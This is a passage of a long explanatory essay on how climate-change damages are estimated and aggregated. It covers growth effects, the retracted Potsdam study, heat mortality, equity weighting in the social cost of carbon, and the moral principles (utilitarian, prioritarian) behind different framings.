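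Burke and colleagues, like Diffenbaugh and Burke, let losses in growth accumulate. Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, argue that this overstates the losses. Countries' growth rates are tied together because they adopt one another's technology, so a hot country can fall behind, but not indefinitely. They estimate that warming has a persistent but not permanent effect on growth, and project that unabated warming would reduce world output by 8–13%. That loss is 25–70% smaller than if growth slowed permanently, and at least three to six times larger than if only the level of income fell.

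*Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), a review of recent research, gives some support to this middle position. Among the studies it covers, those using more flexible methods tend to project some lasting effect on growth.

Other economists put the total much lower or much higher. In an earlier presentation of their work, Nath and colleagues cited an estimate by Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) that 3°C of warming would cost only 1.6% of world output by 2100. Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimate that each degree costs more than 20% in the long run. They measure the effect of world temperature, which they find is more closely linked to extreme weather than national temperature is. Burke and colleagues could not have detected this effect, because their method removes everything that countries share in a given year, including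 world temperature. The 20% figure is for the whole world and does not show how the loss would be divided among countries.

The choice between level and growth effects also changes the regional pattern. Nath and colleagues find that their results differ most from the older estimates in countries that are already very hot or very cold. India's 31% loss and Norway's 34% gain are therefore among the least certain estimates in this literature, even if their direction is right. The modelling study *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies* used Burke and colleagues' curve, so the same caution applies to its finding that the poorest countries would lose more than 20% of output even with warming below 2°C.

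The total loss and the gap between rich and poor countries can also move in opposite directions. When Burke and colleagues allowed for delayed effects of temperature, they projected large losses in cold countries too, which raised the world total but narrowed the gap. An assessor who looked at only one of these measures could therefore misjudge whether the overall picture had got better or worse.

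The direction of the regional effect is better established than either figure. Burke and colleagues projected lower incomes in poor regions with high confidence under every statistical approach they tried. *Climate econometric models indicate solar geoengineering would reduce inter-country income inequality* compared several quite different models of how climate affects growth, and very high emissions increased inequality between countries in all of them. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because such models are all based on past swings in the weather and could share the same mistakes about a permanently hotter climate.

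Newer data also make the effects on countries with intermediate temperatures less certain. *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (2025), a study of regions around the world, found that growth peaks at about 12–15°C, close to the earlier result. But heat had a statistically significant negative effect only in regions averaging 27°C or more. This supports the claim that the hottest places lose but weakens the claim that losses start just above 13°C.

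### The retracted Potsdam study

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published one of the highest estimates so far. They projected that climate change would reduce world income by 19% within 26 years, and by 62% by 2100. Central banks widely used the study, according to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025). The journal *Nature* published two critiques of it in August 2025, and the three researchers retracted it that December.

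One critique concerned the data for a single country, Uzbekistan. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995–1999 were wrongly converted at market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source, so the Uzbek economy appeared to make an enormous jump between 1999 and 2000. Without Uzbekistan, the estimate was close to those in earlier research. The critics included Solomon Hsiang, who had co-written the 2015 study with Burke.

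The other critique, by Christof Schötz, was about uncertainty. Neighbouring regions tend to boom and slump together, so a hundred of them provide much less information than a hundred independent cases. Schötz argued that the results were statistically insignificant once the analysis allowed for this correlation.

The authors' revised analysis lowers the loss from 19% to 17% and widens the likely range from 11–29% to 6–31%. It had not been peer reviewed when they retracted the original. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignores strong correlations between regions that are far apart but in the same economic zone.

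The retraction mostly affects the global total, but it also leaves no peer-reviewed source for the study's claim that the countries least responsible for climate change would lose 60% more income than richer countries. According to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), low-income regions still suffer most in the revised version. The older studies described above did not use the Potsdam results, and neither did the IPCC when it set its risk levels in 2022.

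### Deaths from heat and cold

Mortality measures harm more directly than national income does, because analysts do not have to decide how much a dollar is worth to different people. Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2020), in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, collected death records from 40 countries with 38% of the world's population. They estimated how death rates change on very hot and very cold days, and how this effect varies with age, income and the usual local climate. They extended the results to 24,378 regions covering the whole world, including places without records.

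Extreme heat and extreme cold both kill, and older people are the most vulnerable. A day averaging above 35°C adds about 4 deaths per million people of all ages, but 47 per million among those over 64. Higher incomes and being used to extreme temperatures reduce the danger. A hot day is less deadly in Houston than in Seattle, where such days are rare.

*Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* projects 73 more deaths a year per 100,000 people worldwide by 2100 if emissions are very high. This total is uncertain, and the middle half of the estimates runs from 6 to 101. The death rate rises by 17% in Accra, the capital of Ghana, and falls by 8% in London, where winters become milder. The Climate Impact Lab's summary of the paper gives an increase of about 107 deaths per 100,000 in low-income countries and a decrease of 25 in high-income ones.

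Rich countries still pay for their safety, spending nearly three times as much as poor countries on protection from rising temperatures, such as air conditioning. Poor countries bear more of the harm as deaths, so a comparison has to count both money and deaths to avoid understating the harm to either group.

*Adaptation Roadmap* (Grover-Kopec, Carleton and Greenstone, 2026), the Climate Impact Lab's report on health, uses the same models for 2050 and a more moderate path, on which warming reaches about 2.1°C by then. It projects about 391,000 additional deaths a year in poorer countries and 39,000 in richer ones, although the two groups will have roughly equal populations. The table shows some of the changes behind these totals, compared with 2001–2010.

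| Place | Change in yearly deaths per 100,000 people by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Niger | +68 |
| Burkina Faso | +60 |
| Djibouti | +55 |
| Pakistan | +51 |
| South-eastern Bolivia | +30 |
| Kuwait | +25 |
| Southern United States | About +10 |
| La Paz, Bolivia | −17 |
| Northern United States and Rocky Mountains | −30 to −60 |
| Scandinavian countries | A fall of more than 70 |

The report also gives a world average of 1.4 extra deaths per 100,000, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. In a population of roughly 9 billion, that rate would mean about 130,000 extra deaths a year, but the totals for the two income groups add up to 430,000. Either total implies an average far smaller than the increase in Niger. The much larger number for 2100 is consistent with these results because it assumes higher emissions and another half-century of warming.

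Poverty and harm do not always go together. Rwanda and Burundi are among the 20 countries with the largest projected falls in deaths, while wealthy Kuwait is among the 20 with the largest increases. Cold places can see substantial gains in lives saved, but their savings on heating are fairly small. Needing less heating fuel would save a European about €53 on a current gas bill, according to the energy report by Grover-Kopec and colleagues.

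### How much can economic growth protect people?

In the health report, the world average is projected to rise by 1.4 deaths per 100,000 by 2050 with income growth, and by 10.7 without it. Djibouti and Kuwait have similar climates, but the projected increase is more than twice as large in Djibouti, which the authors attribute largely to Kuwait's wealth.

This seems to conflict with Burke and colleagues' finding that wealth does little to protect an economy from heat. Both results could be right, since air conditioning may keep an old person alive without saving the harvest or letting a builder work through the afternoon. Similarly, deaths from storms and floods have fallen in recent decades as countries improved warnings and shelter, but Burke and colleagues note that economies have generally not caught up after tropical cyclones.

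The optimistic result is uncertain for two reasons. Carleton and colleagues estimated how income protects people by comparing richer and poorer places, which also differ in other ways. They call the relationship an association, so a country may not become safer at the estimated rate as it grows richer. The projections also take future growth from a standard scenario. If warming slows growth in hot countries, as many of the income studies suggest, the places that most need protection will take longer to afford it.

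### Food and hunger

The evidence on hunger is weaker than the evidence on deaths. As with income, the location of the harm is easier to predict than its size. The upper end of the IPCC's projection for the number of people at risk of hunger in 2050 is ten times the lower end, but most of them would be in Africa and Asia.

Hunger depends on who owns land and who buys food, as well as on crop yields. A farmer who loses a harvest has less to eat and less to sell. If food prices rise, a family in the city may go hungry, while a farmer whose crop survives may benefit. Two countries with equal losses of grain could therefore have very different numbers of hungry people.

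### Differences within countries

The best evidence on differences within countries compares places. In Bolivia, deaths fall in La Paz and rise in the hot lowlands. The national figure combines the two, so a government that used it to plan cooling or health services would send too little help to the lowlands.

There is much less evidence on differences between households in the same place. Carleton and colleagues divide the world into 24,378 regions, compared with about 170 countries in earlier work, but each region still contains about 300,000 people on average. The model treats people of the same age in a region as identical, so its results can't show how the harm differs between a family with air conditioning and a neighbour who works outdoors and sleeps under a metal roof.

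Surveys of access to cooling give some idea of how much this leaves out. The trade publication Refindustry reports an assessment of 77 hot countries that found 339 million poor people in rural areas and 746 million in cities at high risk of lacking adequate cooling. The energy-access organisation SEforALL cites a projection that up to 4 billion people will still lack air conditioning in 2050, even under optimistic assumptions. These figures count people at risk and don't measure how many will die or lose income.

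Mortality records are also missing from many regions where heat is likely to be most deadly. For people over 64, Carleton and colleagues estimate that a very hot day is about 50% more deadly in regions without mortality data than in regions with it. Some of the largest projected harms are therefore extrapolated from richer or cooler places. Even good regional records would not capture differences between households. A region's average income can rise while its poorest families still can't afford to run a fan, and the projections would treat that region as better protected.

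## How can the same damages give different global totals?

The same warming, with the same physical effects, can appear as a gain or a loss for the world, depending on how an analyst adds up the regional estimates. In 1999 the economist Richard Tol estimated what 1°C of warming would do to nine regions, and Smith and colleagues included his results in their 2001 chapter. The world gains 2.3% of its output in a simple sum of dollars, loses 2.7% when effects are valued at world average prices, and gains 0.2% when poorer regions are given extra weight.

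### Three ways to add up nine regions

Tol's regional estimates for 1°C look like this, with gains shown as positive numbers:

| Region | Effect on income (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Europe | +3.7 | 2.2 |
| North America | +3.4 | 1.2 |
| China, Laos, North Korea and Vietnam | +2.1 | 5.0 |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | +2.0 | 3.8 |
| Middle East | +1.1 | 2.2 |
| OECD Pacific | +1.0 | 1.1 |
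| Latin America | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| South and Southeast Asia | −1.7 | 1.1 |
| Africa | −4.1 | 2.2 |

The simple sum adds up each region's gain or loss in dollars and divides the total by world output, so each region counts in proportion to the size of its economy. North America and western Europe have the largest economies and both gain more than 3%, so their gains in dollars far exceed Africa's losses.

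The global total depends on whether a model values physical losses at regional or world average prices. Models have to put a price on harms that have no market, such as deaths, and usually set it higher where people earn more. *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change* (Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol, 2007) describes a later version of Tol's model, FUND, which values a death at 200 times the yearly income per person in the region where it happens. That is $6 million where income is $30,000 and $300,000 where it is $1,500, so in a simple sum one death in the richer region counts as much as 20 in the poorer one. At world average prices, a death has the same value everywhere, so harm in poor regions adds much more to the total.

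Equity weighting keeps the local prices but multiplies each region's gain or loss by a factor that is larger for poorer regions. The usual factor is the world's income per person divided by the region's. With this factor, the total becomes the population-weighted average of the percentages in the table. The average is close to zero because the losses in Africa and in South and Southeast Asia almost cancel the gains in China and the rich countries.

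Smith and colleagues had very low confidence in any of the individual numbers. The three totals have standard deviations of 1.0, 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points, which the chapter treats as lower bounds on the real uncertainty. Still, the highest and lowest totals are 5 points apart. Better climate science would not close that gap by itself, but it would reduce the uncertainty in the equity-weighted total, much of which comes from China. If China lost 2% instead of gaining 2%, that total would be negative too.

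The choice of weights matters much less in another study in the chapter. William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost the world 1.5% of output if regions are weighted by output, and 1.9% if they are weighted by population. Nearly every region in their study loses, so the total is a loss under either weighting. In Tol's results, some regions gain a lot and others lose a lot, so the weights determine whether the total is a gain or a loss.

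Tol's figures also come close to the case Smith and colleagues described, in which most people lose even though the monetary total is positive. The three regions that lose held about half the world's population in the 1990s. But a head count ignores the size of each loss, so a Latin American who loses 0.1% of income counts as much as an African who loses 4.1%.

### Where the equity weight comes from

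The case for weighting starts from the assumption that an extra dollar is worth less to people who already have more. Economists often describe the welfare, or utility, that a person gets from consuming an amount c with this formula:

U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or log c when η = 1

Inequality aversion, η (eta), sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption c rises. That value is c^(−η), the slope of the formula. If we treat income as equal to consumption, a small loss of D dollars lowers the welfare of a person with income y by about D × y^(−η).

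This result is in units of welfare, which governments can't compare with the cost of a power station. To convert it into dollars, an analyst divides by the value of a dollar to some reference person. For a reference person with the mean income ȳ, that value is ȳ^(−η), so

weighted loss = D × (ȳ / y)^η

The factor (ȳ / y)^η is the equity weight. Someone with the mean income has a weight of 1 for any η. Someone with half the mean income has a weight of 2 if η is 1, about 2.6 if η is 1.4, and 4 if η is 2. The formula is accurate only for small losses. If a person loses a large part of their income, each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before, so the formula understates the harm.

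With η = 0, every weight equals 1 and the total is a simple sum of dollars. With η = 1, the weighted loss becomes ȳ × (D / y), which is the mean income multiplied by the share of income that the person loses. Adding this up over N people and dividing by their total income, N × ȳ, gives

(1/N) × Σ (Dᵢ / yᵢ)

When η is 1, the total reflects the average percentage loss, with each person counting once. A farmer who loses $20 out of $1,000 and a banker who loses $2,000 out of $100,000 add equally to the total. As η rises above 1, the poorest people count for more and more. Anthoff and colleagues note that as η approaches infinity, only what happens to the worst-off person matters.

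The effect of the weights depends on how a model prices a death. If it values a death at 200 times local income, a weight with η = 1 cancels the local income exactly, and every death counts the same. With η = 1.4, the weight overcorrects, and a death in a country with a twentieth of another's income counts 3.3 times as much as a death in the richer country. James Mirrlees (1978) warned, as Anthoff and colleagues report, that prices for things people don't buy in markets may already reflect differences in income and so conflict with the weights. An analyst who wants to use a higher η and still treat all deaths alike has to price deaths in some other way.

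### How the weights move a danger threshold

An invented example can isolate the effect of the weights. Suppose the world consists of two groups of equal size. People in the rich group earn $40,000 a year and people in the poor group earn $2,000. Warming affects them as follows, with gains shown as negative losses:

| Warming | Loss to the rich group | Loss to the poor group | World loss, η = 0 | World loss, η = 1 |
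|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | −1% | 3% | −0.8% | 1.0% |
| 2°C | 0% | 7% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 3°C | 2% | 12% | 2.5% | 7.0% |

At 3°C, a rich person loses $800 and a poor person loses $240. Together they lose $1,040, or 2.5% of their joint income of $42,000. With η = 1, the world loss is instead the average of their percentage losses, 2% for the rich person and 12% for the poor person, which is 7%.

Now suppose everyone agrees that a 2% loss is dangerous. If losses start from zero and change linearly between the temperatures in the table, the poor group reaches the danger point at about 0.7°C. The world reaches it at 1.4°C with η = 1 and at 2.8°C with η = 0. The rich group reaches it at 3°C.

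Other values of η need a measure that doesn't depend on whose dollar the analyst uses. One such measure is the equal percentage cut in everyone's income that would do the same harm to total welfare:

equivalent loss = Σ Dᵢ yᵢ^(−η) / Σ yᵢ^(1−η)

With η = 0 or η = 1, this gives the same totals as the table. With η = 1.4, the world reaches the danger point at about 1.0°C, and with η = 2, at about 0.7°C, almost as early as the poor group does on its own.

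At 2.8°C, where the simple sum first shows danger, the poor group has already lost nearly 11% of its income. This barely changes the sum, because the poor group earns less than 5% of the world's income. Even if warming took all of the poor group's income, the simple sum would show a loss of 4.8%.

The four thresholds differ by up to 2.3°C, although the harms and the definition of danger are the same for all of them. The large income gap and early gains for the rich were chosen to exaggerate this effect. If both groups lost the same percentage at each temperature, every value of η would give the same threshold. The effect of weighting therefore depends on how much percentage losses differ between groups, and the regional studies disagree about that.

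### What weighting does to the social cost of carbon

Equity weights influence government decisions mainly through the social cost of carbon, an estimate in money of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A government can compare this estimate with the cost of cutting emissions through, for example, a regulation that costs $100 a tonne. Most of the damage falls on people in other countries and in the future, so the estimate depends heavily on how much their losses count.

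Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1997), in *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages*, helped bring equity weights into the debate on international climate policy. They calculated weighted totals for climate damage as a whole, rather than the damage from one more tonne of emissions. Their method also let aversion to inequality differ from aversion to risk, whereas many later studies use one number for both.

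Anthoff and colleagues calculated the damage from one more tonne of carbon in 16 regions up to the year 2300. They used η = 1 and expressed the damage in dollars as an average American would value them. In the model's standard scenario, weighting raised the figure from $74 to $1,097 when future welfare counted as much as present welfare, and from $15 to $263 when welfare counted for 1% less with each year of delay. These figures look high beside most others because a tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

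Weighting can make climate change look better or worse. When future welfare counted for 3% less each year, FUND showed a small net benefit from an extra tonne. Weighting then increased that benefit in three of the five scenarios, for example from $3.80 to $31.60 in one with rapid economic growth. It reduced the benefit in the standard scenario and turned a benefit of $2.40 into damage of $2.50 in a scenario with slow growth. A high yearly discount makes the effects of the next few decades dominate the total, and FUND projects gains in some poor regions over that period as well as losses.

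The estimate also depends on how finely the world is divided, because regional averages hide the poorest countries, which would get the largest weights. Anthoff and colleagues corrected for income differences between countries within each region, assuming those differences stayed constant in relative terms. In the rapid-growth scenario, with equal weight for future welfare, this raised the estimate from $269 to $352. Assuming instead that the differences widened over time raised it to $500.

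More recent models project more damage. *Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon* (Prest, Rennels and colleagues, 2024) uses GIVE, a model that estimates damage country by country. Without weights, the model's central estimate is $185 per tonne of carbon dioxide. With η = 1.4 and a yearly discount on future welfare of 0.1%, the weighted estimate is more than $1,300. With a yearly discount of 1.5%, it is about $400.

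Those two weighted figures differ from the $185 in both their weights and their time discounting. To isolate the effect of the weights, Prest and colleagues compared runs that differed only in the weighting between countries. At η = 1.4, weighting multiplied the social cost of carbon by nearly 8. For η between 1 and 1.5, the factor ranged from about 4 to 10, and at η = 2 it was more than 25. The analysis ignores inequality within countries, and they expect that including it would raise the figure further.

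Isolating the weights was necessary because η also affects how much the future counts. If people in 2100 are richer than people today, a dollar lost then does less harm, by the same reasoning that makes a dollar lost by a rich person today less harmful. The standard formula for the discount rate is

r = ρ + ηg

where ρ is the yearly discount on future welfare and g is the growth rate of the economy. Suppose that ρ is 0.1% and g is 2%. With η = 1 the discount rate is 2.1%, and $100 of damage a century from now counts as $12.50 today. With η = 2 the rate is 4.1%, and the same damage counts as $1.80.

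A higher η therefore gives more weight to today's poor and less to the future. In Prest and colleagues' results, the social cost of carbon first falls as η rises from zero, because the discount on a richer future has the stronger effect, and then rises as the extra weight on poor countries becomes the stronger effect. In the rapid-growth scenario that Anthoff and colleagues studied, raising η from 0.5 to 1.2 cut the estimate from $741 to $188. People who care more about inequality could therefore arrive at a lower carbon price if they use the same η for differences between countries and between generations.

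### Whose dollar is it?

The equity weight depends on the income of the reference person, and the derivation above used the mean. Another choice multiplies every weight by the same number. Anthoff and colleagues show how much this affects the result for one scenario, with η = 1:

| Method | Damage per tonne of carbon, future welfare counts equally | Damage per tonne of carbon, 1% yearly discount on welfare |
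|---|---|---|
| No weights | $26.30 | $3.50 |
| Weighted, sub-Saharan African income | $3.40 | $0.60 |
| Weighted, world average income | $50.30 | $8.80 |
| Weighted, United States income | $269.40 | $47.00 |
| Weighted, income in Japan and South Korea | $354.20 | $61.90 |

All four weighted rows represent the same loss of welfare, although the highest figure is about 100 times the lowest. The figures differ because a dollar means more to a poor person, so a given amount of harm equals fewer of a poor person's dollars. This is why weighting seems to reduce the damage when sub-Saharan African income is the reference.

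Prest and colleagues compare the reference income to a unit of measurement. The choice of reference income can't change the result of a cost-benefit analysis as long as costs and benefits use the same one. Suppose, for the two groups in the invented example with η = 1, that one more tonne would cost a poor person $1 and that a rich person could prevent it for $12. The damage is $20 and the cost is $12 in the rich person's dollars, or $1 and 60 cents in the poor person's. Preventing the tonne is worthwhile either way.

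With the mean income of $21,000 as the reference, the weighted damage is $10.50 and the weighted cost is $6.30, so the measure is worthwhile. But an analyst might easily compare the $10.50 with the unweighted cost of $12 and wrongly reject the measure. Anthoff and colleagues warn that people could misuse figures based on world average income in this way. They recommend using the income of the country making the decision, since its government can then compare the result directly with its own costs. They call this a "Kantian perspective" because the government values damage to foreigners as if it fell on its own people.

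When weighting makes the social cost of carbon several times higher, the increase depends partly on the choice of unit. With equal weight for future welfare, weighting raises the figure in the table about tenfold if American income is the reference, but only about doubles it if world average income is. The rest of the increase comes from expressing the world's losses in the dollars of people who are much richer than average. The eightfold increase that Prest and colleagues found also uses American income, which is above the incomes of more than 90% of the world's people. Their figure is the right one for judging costs that fall on typical Americans, but it does not mean that a simple sum misses seven-eighths of the harm.

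### Official practice

Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, weights damage across world regions in its recommended values. According to Prest and colleagues, the weighting uses German income as the reference. The agency's *Handbuch Umweltkosten* (Eser, Matthey and Bünger, 2025) recommends €990 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 if the welfare of all generations counts equally, and €345 if future welfare counts for 1% less each year. It asks analysts who use one value to test their results with the other. Both values come from a version of GIVE that the economist David Anthoff adapted for the agency.

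Umweltbundesamt's *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026) gives two values for emissions in 2026, €1,000 and €350 a tonne. The previous edition (2024) gave €880 and €300 for emissions in 2024. Both values in each edition include equity weights, so the gap between them comes only from how they treat future generations. A project that cuts emissions at €500 a tonne would pass a cost-benefit test at €1,000 but not at €350.

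The United States had not used such weights in its cost-benefit analysis by August 2024, when Prest and colleagues published their study. In December 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a social cost of carbon of $190 per tonne, more than three times the earlier figure, mainly because the government had lowered its discount rate from 3% to 2%. That estimate averages the results of GIVE and two other models, without equity weights. The American and German agencies relied partly on the same damage model, so much of the difference between $190 and €990 reflects how they weighted losses across countries and generations.

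American guidelines issued in November 2023 did permit weighting. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for how federal agencies analyse regulations, suggested η = 1.4 and the median American income as the reference. Weighting was optional, but an agency that used it had to apply it to all costs and benefits. The agency could present the weighted result as its main analysis or as a supplement to an unweighted one. The guidelines gave little advice on when to use weights, and none on how to apply them to people outside the United States. Prest and colleagues extended the same formula to other countries themselves.

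Weights based on US median income would be above 1 for about half of Americans and below 1 for the other half, so they would partly offset each other in an analysis of a domestic regulation. Climate damage also affects people in other countries, and almost all of them would have a weight above 1. The same weighting can therefore make a modest difference to an analysis of American air quality but multiply the social cost of carbon.

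Britain also lets officials use distributional weights in cost-benefit analysis, and its first official estimate of the social cost of carbon, in 2002, included them.

### Objections to weighting

One objection is that cash would help the poor more cheaply than a high price on carbon. In the earlier example, a rich person spends $12 to spare a poor person a loss of $1. If the rich person instead emitted the tonne and gave the poor person $2, both would be better off. On this view, analysts should add up dollars without weights, choose the policy with the largest total, and leave governments to compensate the losers.

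The reasoning is sound if the payment is made, but Prest and colleagues point out that such compensation is rare in practice. *On the Uses of Benefit-Cost Reasoning in Choosing Policy Toward Global Climate Change* (1997) argues that when a policy has large effects on the distribution of income, and nobody can count on other policies to correct them, a simple sum of gains and losses is unlikely to be ethically convincing or to predict what governments will do. Climate change meets both conditions. Many of its victims live in other countries or are not yet born, and no existing institution could reliably carry a payment from today's emitters to a farmer in Niger in 2090.

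The objection still matters for choosing a policy. A government with a fixed sum to spend on poor people abroad should ask whether clinics or crop insurance would help them more than emission cuts. But the answer doesn't make the original harm smaller. If compensation arrives, an analyst can subtract it from the poor group's loss before applying the weight.

Critics also object that governments don't treat foreigners this way in other policies. With American income as the reference and η = 1.4, a dollar lost by someone with a twentieth of that income counts as $66. A government that applied this weight to its whole budget would have to send much of it abroad, because hardly any domestic programme could do as much good per dollar. Judging by their foreign aid budgets, governments seem to care far less about inequality between countries than this weight implies.

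Anthoff and colleagues accept that there are very good reasons for climate policy to be consistent with taxes and foreign aid, but they deny that this settles the matter, since a tax code may be unfair and shouldn't then be copied. Consistency could equally be a reason to change the aid budget. A person might also hold that a country owes more to people it harms than to people it could help, which would justify different weights for damage and for aid. That argument depends on moral principles that aren't in the formula.

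A government that doesn't weight damages by income still has to decide how much to count harm to foreigners. Prest and colleagues say it can ignore damage abroad, count a dollar of it the same as a dollar of damage at home, or weight it by income. Moving from the first option to the second can change the social cost of carbon about tenfold, and then adding weights can have a roughly equal effect. An unweighted global total already treats foreigners more generously than most domestic policy does, so anyone who rejects weights because they depart from ordinary practice would have the same reason to reject the unweighted total.

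A third complaint is that η is arbitrary. Economists have tried to infer it from how much people pay to avoid risk, how they save, and how steeply governments tax higher incomes. The American figure of 1.4 came from a survey of such evidence. Most estimates lie between 1 and 2, although the economist David Pearce suggested 0.5 to 1.2 for climate policy. Prest and colleagues show that moving from 1.4 to 2 more than triples the effect of weighting on the social cost of carbon.

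The evidence also can't settle which value is right. A person's willingness to gamble with their own income shows something about how useful money is to them at different levels of wealth, but not how much one person's loss should count against another's gain. Anthoff and colleagues write that no logical rule makes the two numbers equal, and that choosing the level of inequality aversion is almost impossible without some discussion of ethics.

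Leaving out the weights doesn't avoid that discussion, because a simple sum sets η = 0, which assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a hungry person as to a rich one. Hardly anyone believes that. An analyst can make the choice visible by reporting results for several values of η. In the invented example, moving from η = 0 to η = 1 lowers the danger point by 1.4°C, and moving from η = 1 to η = 2 lowers it by another 0.7°C. Here, two analysts who choose different values within the usual range of η get results closer to each other's than to those of someone who simply adds up dollars.

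## Which moral principles support each framing?

An equity weight makes a poor person's loss count for more, but a large enough gain elsewhere can still cancel it. Philosophers disagree about when, if ever, one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Depending on their answer, they have reason to consider the global total, the people who suffer most, or both.

*Social, Economic, and Ethical Concepts and Methods* (Kolstad, Urama et al., 2014), a chapter of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions, separates questions of value, about what makes the world better or worse, from questions of justice, about what people are entitled to. A rich country might pay for a poor country's sea wall because the money does more good there, or because its own emissions made the wall necessary. Adding up costs and benefits can measure value but not what people are owed.

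Kolstad and colleagues write that they are giving governments the tools to answer ethical questions rather than answering them. But they aren't completely neutral. Their summary advises, with medium confidence, that cost-benefit analysis may need distributional weights. They could give this advice without choosing a moral principle because several rival principles imply it.

### The sum of wellbeing

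Utilitarians add up the wellbeing, w, of all J people affected and give no value to how it is divided:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_J

A utilitarian would call warming dangerous if it threatened a large fall in total wellbeing. That supports the aggregate reason for concern, but not a simple sum of dollars. If an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, a utilitarian has to give the poor person's dollar more weight.

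The political theorist Carl Knight, in *Climate Change, Fundamental Interests, and Global Justice*, provides figures that show the difference. He adapts estimates by Mendelsohn, Dinar and Williams (2006) of how warming would affect markets in four groups of countries, each with a quarter of the world's people in 2100. The effects are in billions of dollars a year:

| Group of countries | 2°C | 3.5°C | 5°C |
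|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | −21.9 | −53.3 | −80.4 |
| Second quarter | −7.8 | −27.9 | −50.8 |
| Third quarter | +25.6 | +4.2 | −22.4 |
| Richest quarter | +56.7 | +44.2 | +3.2 |
| World | +52.6 | −32.8 | −150.4 |

Knight gives no baseline for the temperatures, and the effects are far smaller than those in most studies of national income. The table is more useful for comparing principles than for predicting damage.

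In dollars, the world gains at 2°C of warming and starts to lose at about 2.9°C, if the total changes evenly between the columns. But at 2°C the poorest quarter loses 0.34% of its income while the richest gains 0.04%, and the average of the four quarters' percentages is a small loss. A utilitarian who thinks a given percentage change in income matters equally to everyone would therefore already object to 2°C, whereas someone who added up the dollars would welcome it.

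The simple sum also involves a moral judgment. Kolstad and colleagues note that in the IPCC's 1995 assessment, leaving out the weights made an American life worth perhaps 20 times as much as an Indian one. Suppose an American would pay $5 million for 30 more years of healthy life and an Indian would pay $250,000. If an analyst counts their dollars equally, the American's years count 20 times as much. To count their years equally, the analyst must give the Indian's dollar 20 times the weight. Kolstad and colleagues think counting years equally is closer to the truth when comparing very rich and very poor countries.

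Weighting doesn't answer John Rawls's objection that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons. Someone might accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. An islander who loses her home gets nothing from a German's lower heating bill. Kolstad and colleagues note that a cost-benefit analysis might favour letting a Pacific island drown, because few people live there and saving it would require costly emission cuts around the world. The islanders might still have a right not to lose their homes to other countries' emissions.

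A utilitarian can reply that every policy leaves someone worse off. Cutting emissions puts coal miners out of work, so a government that never let one person's benefit outweigh another's loss couldn't cut emissions either. This shows that some trade-offs are unavoidable, but not that many small gains can justify any loss, however severe.

Utilitarians also disagree about how to judge outcomes in which the number of people changes. Severe warming could cause the population to collapse, or even human extinction. Utilitarians who add up wellbeing would count the loss of all the good lives that people would otherwise have lived, while those who average it would not regard a smaller population as bad in itself. Many policies aim to raise wellbeing per person, so officials may be using the average without considering this consequence.

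### Priority to the worse off

Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) begins with an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. Moving to the city would let the second child get special treatment, while moving to a suburb would benefit the healthy child more. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the handicapped child, although other considerations could outweigh that urgency.

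According to what Parfit calls the Priority View, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. The utilitarian case for giving more weight to a poor person's dollar is that money does less for people who have more of it. In *On giving priority to the worse off* (1991), Parfit instead bases priority on the diminishing moral importance of wellbeing itself. Suppose a doctor could give one extra year of equally good life to either a rich patient or a poor one. A utilitarian would be indifferent, but someone who accepts the Priority View would help the poor patient.

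Someone who gives priority to the worse off could therefore call warming dangerous even if total wellbeing rose, as long as people who were already badly off lost enough. This is a strong reason to assess the distribution of harm separately. The priority view also fits the IPCC's focus on severe harm to vulnerable people rather than on inequality itself.

If inequality were bad in itself, any event that reduced it would be good in at least one way, even a storm that cost rich people money and helped nobody. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. Prioritarians avoid it because, on their view, the storm is not good in any way.

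Some egalitarians avoid the objection in another way, by regarding inequality as unjust only when people have acted wrongly. Parfit imagines a gust of wind that scatters some resources unequally just as people are about to share them out equally. On some views of this kind, nobody has to even out the shares. Egalitarians who hold such views could object to the harm from today's climate change, because human emissions cause it, but they might not object to the same harm from a natural change in climate. Other egalitarians apply equality only within a single community, and Parfit notes that they might support less redistribution worldwide than a utilitarian would.

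Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that the Priority View treats a choice about one person's future too much like a choice between different people. Suppose a woman will develop either a slight or a severe disability, and must choose now between a treatment for one and a treatment for the other. If the expected benefits are equal, she could reasonably be indifferent. A believer in priority would still favour treating the severe disability, as if the two disabilities would affect different people. Parfit responded to this and other criticisms in *Another defence of the priority view* (2012). The problem has little effect on the distributional reason for concern, because Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that the worse off have a stronger claim when different people gain and lose, as they do from climate change.

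### A strict rule for the worst off can mislead

Parfit's principle gives extra weight to people who are worse off, but it doesn't always put the worst-off group first. Knight criticises a stricter rule that always gives that group priority. He calls this rule prioritarianism, though the name usually refers to Parfit's more moderate view. Under the strict rule, a tiny gain for the worst-off group must come before a gain thousands of times larger for everyone else.

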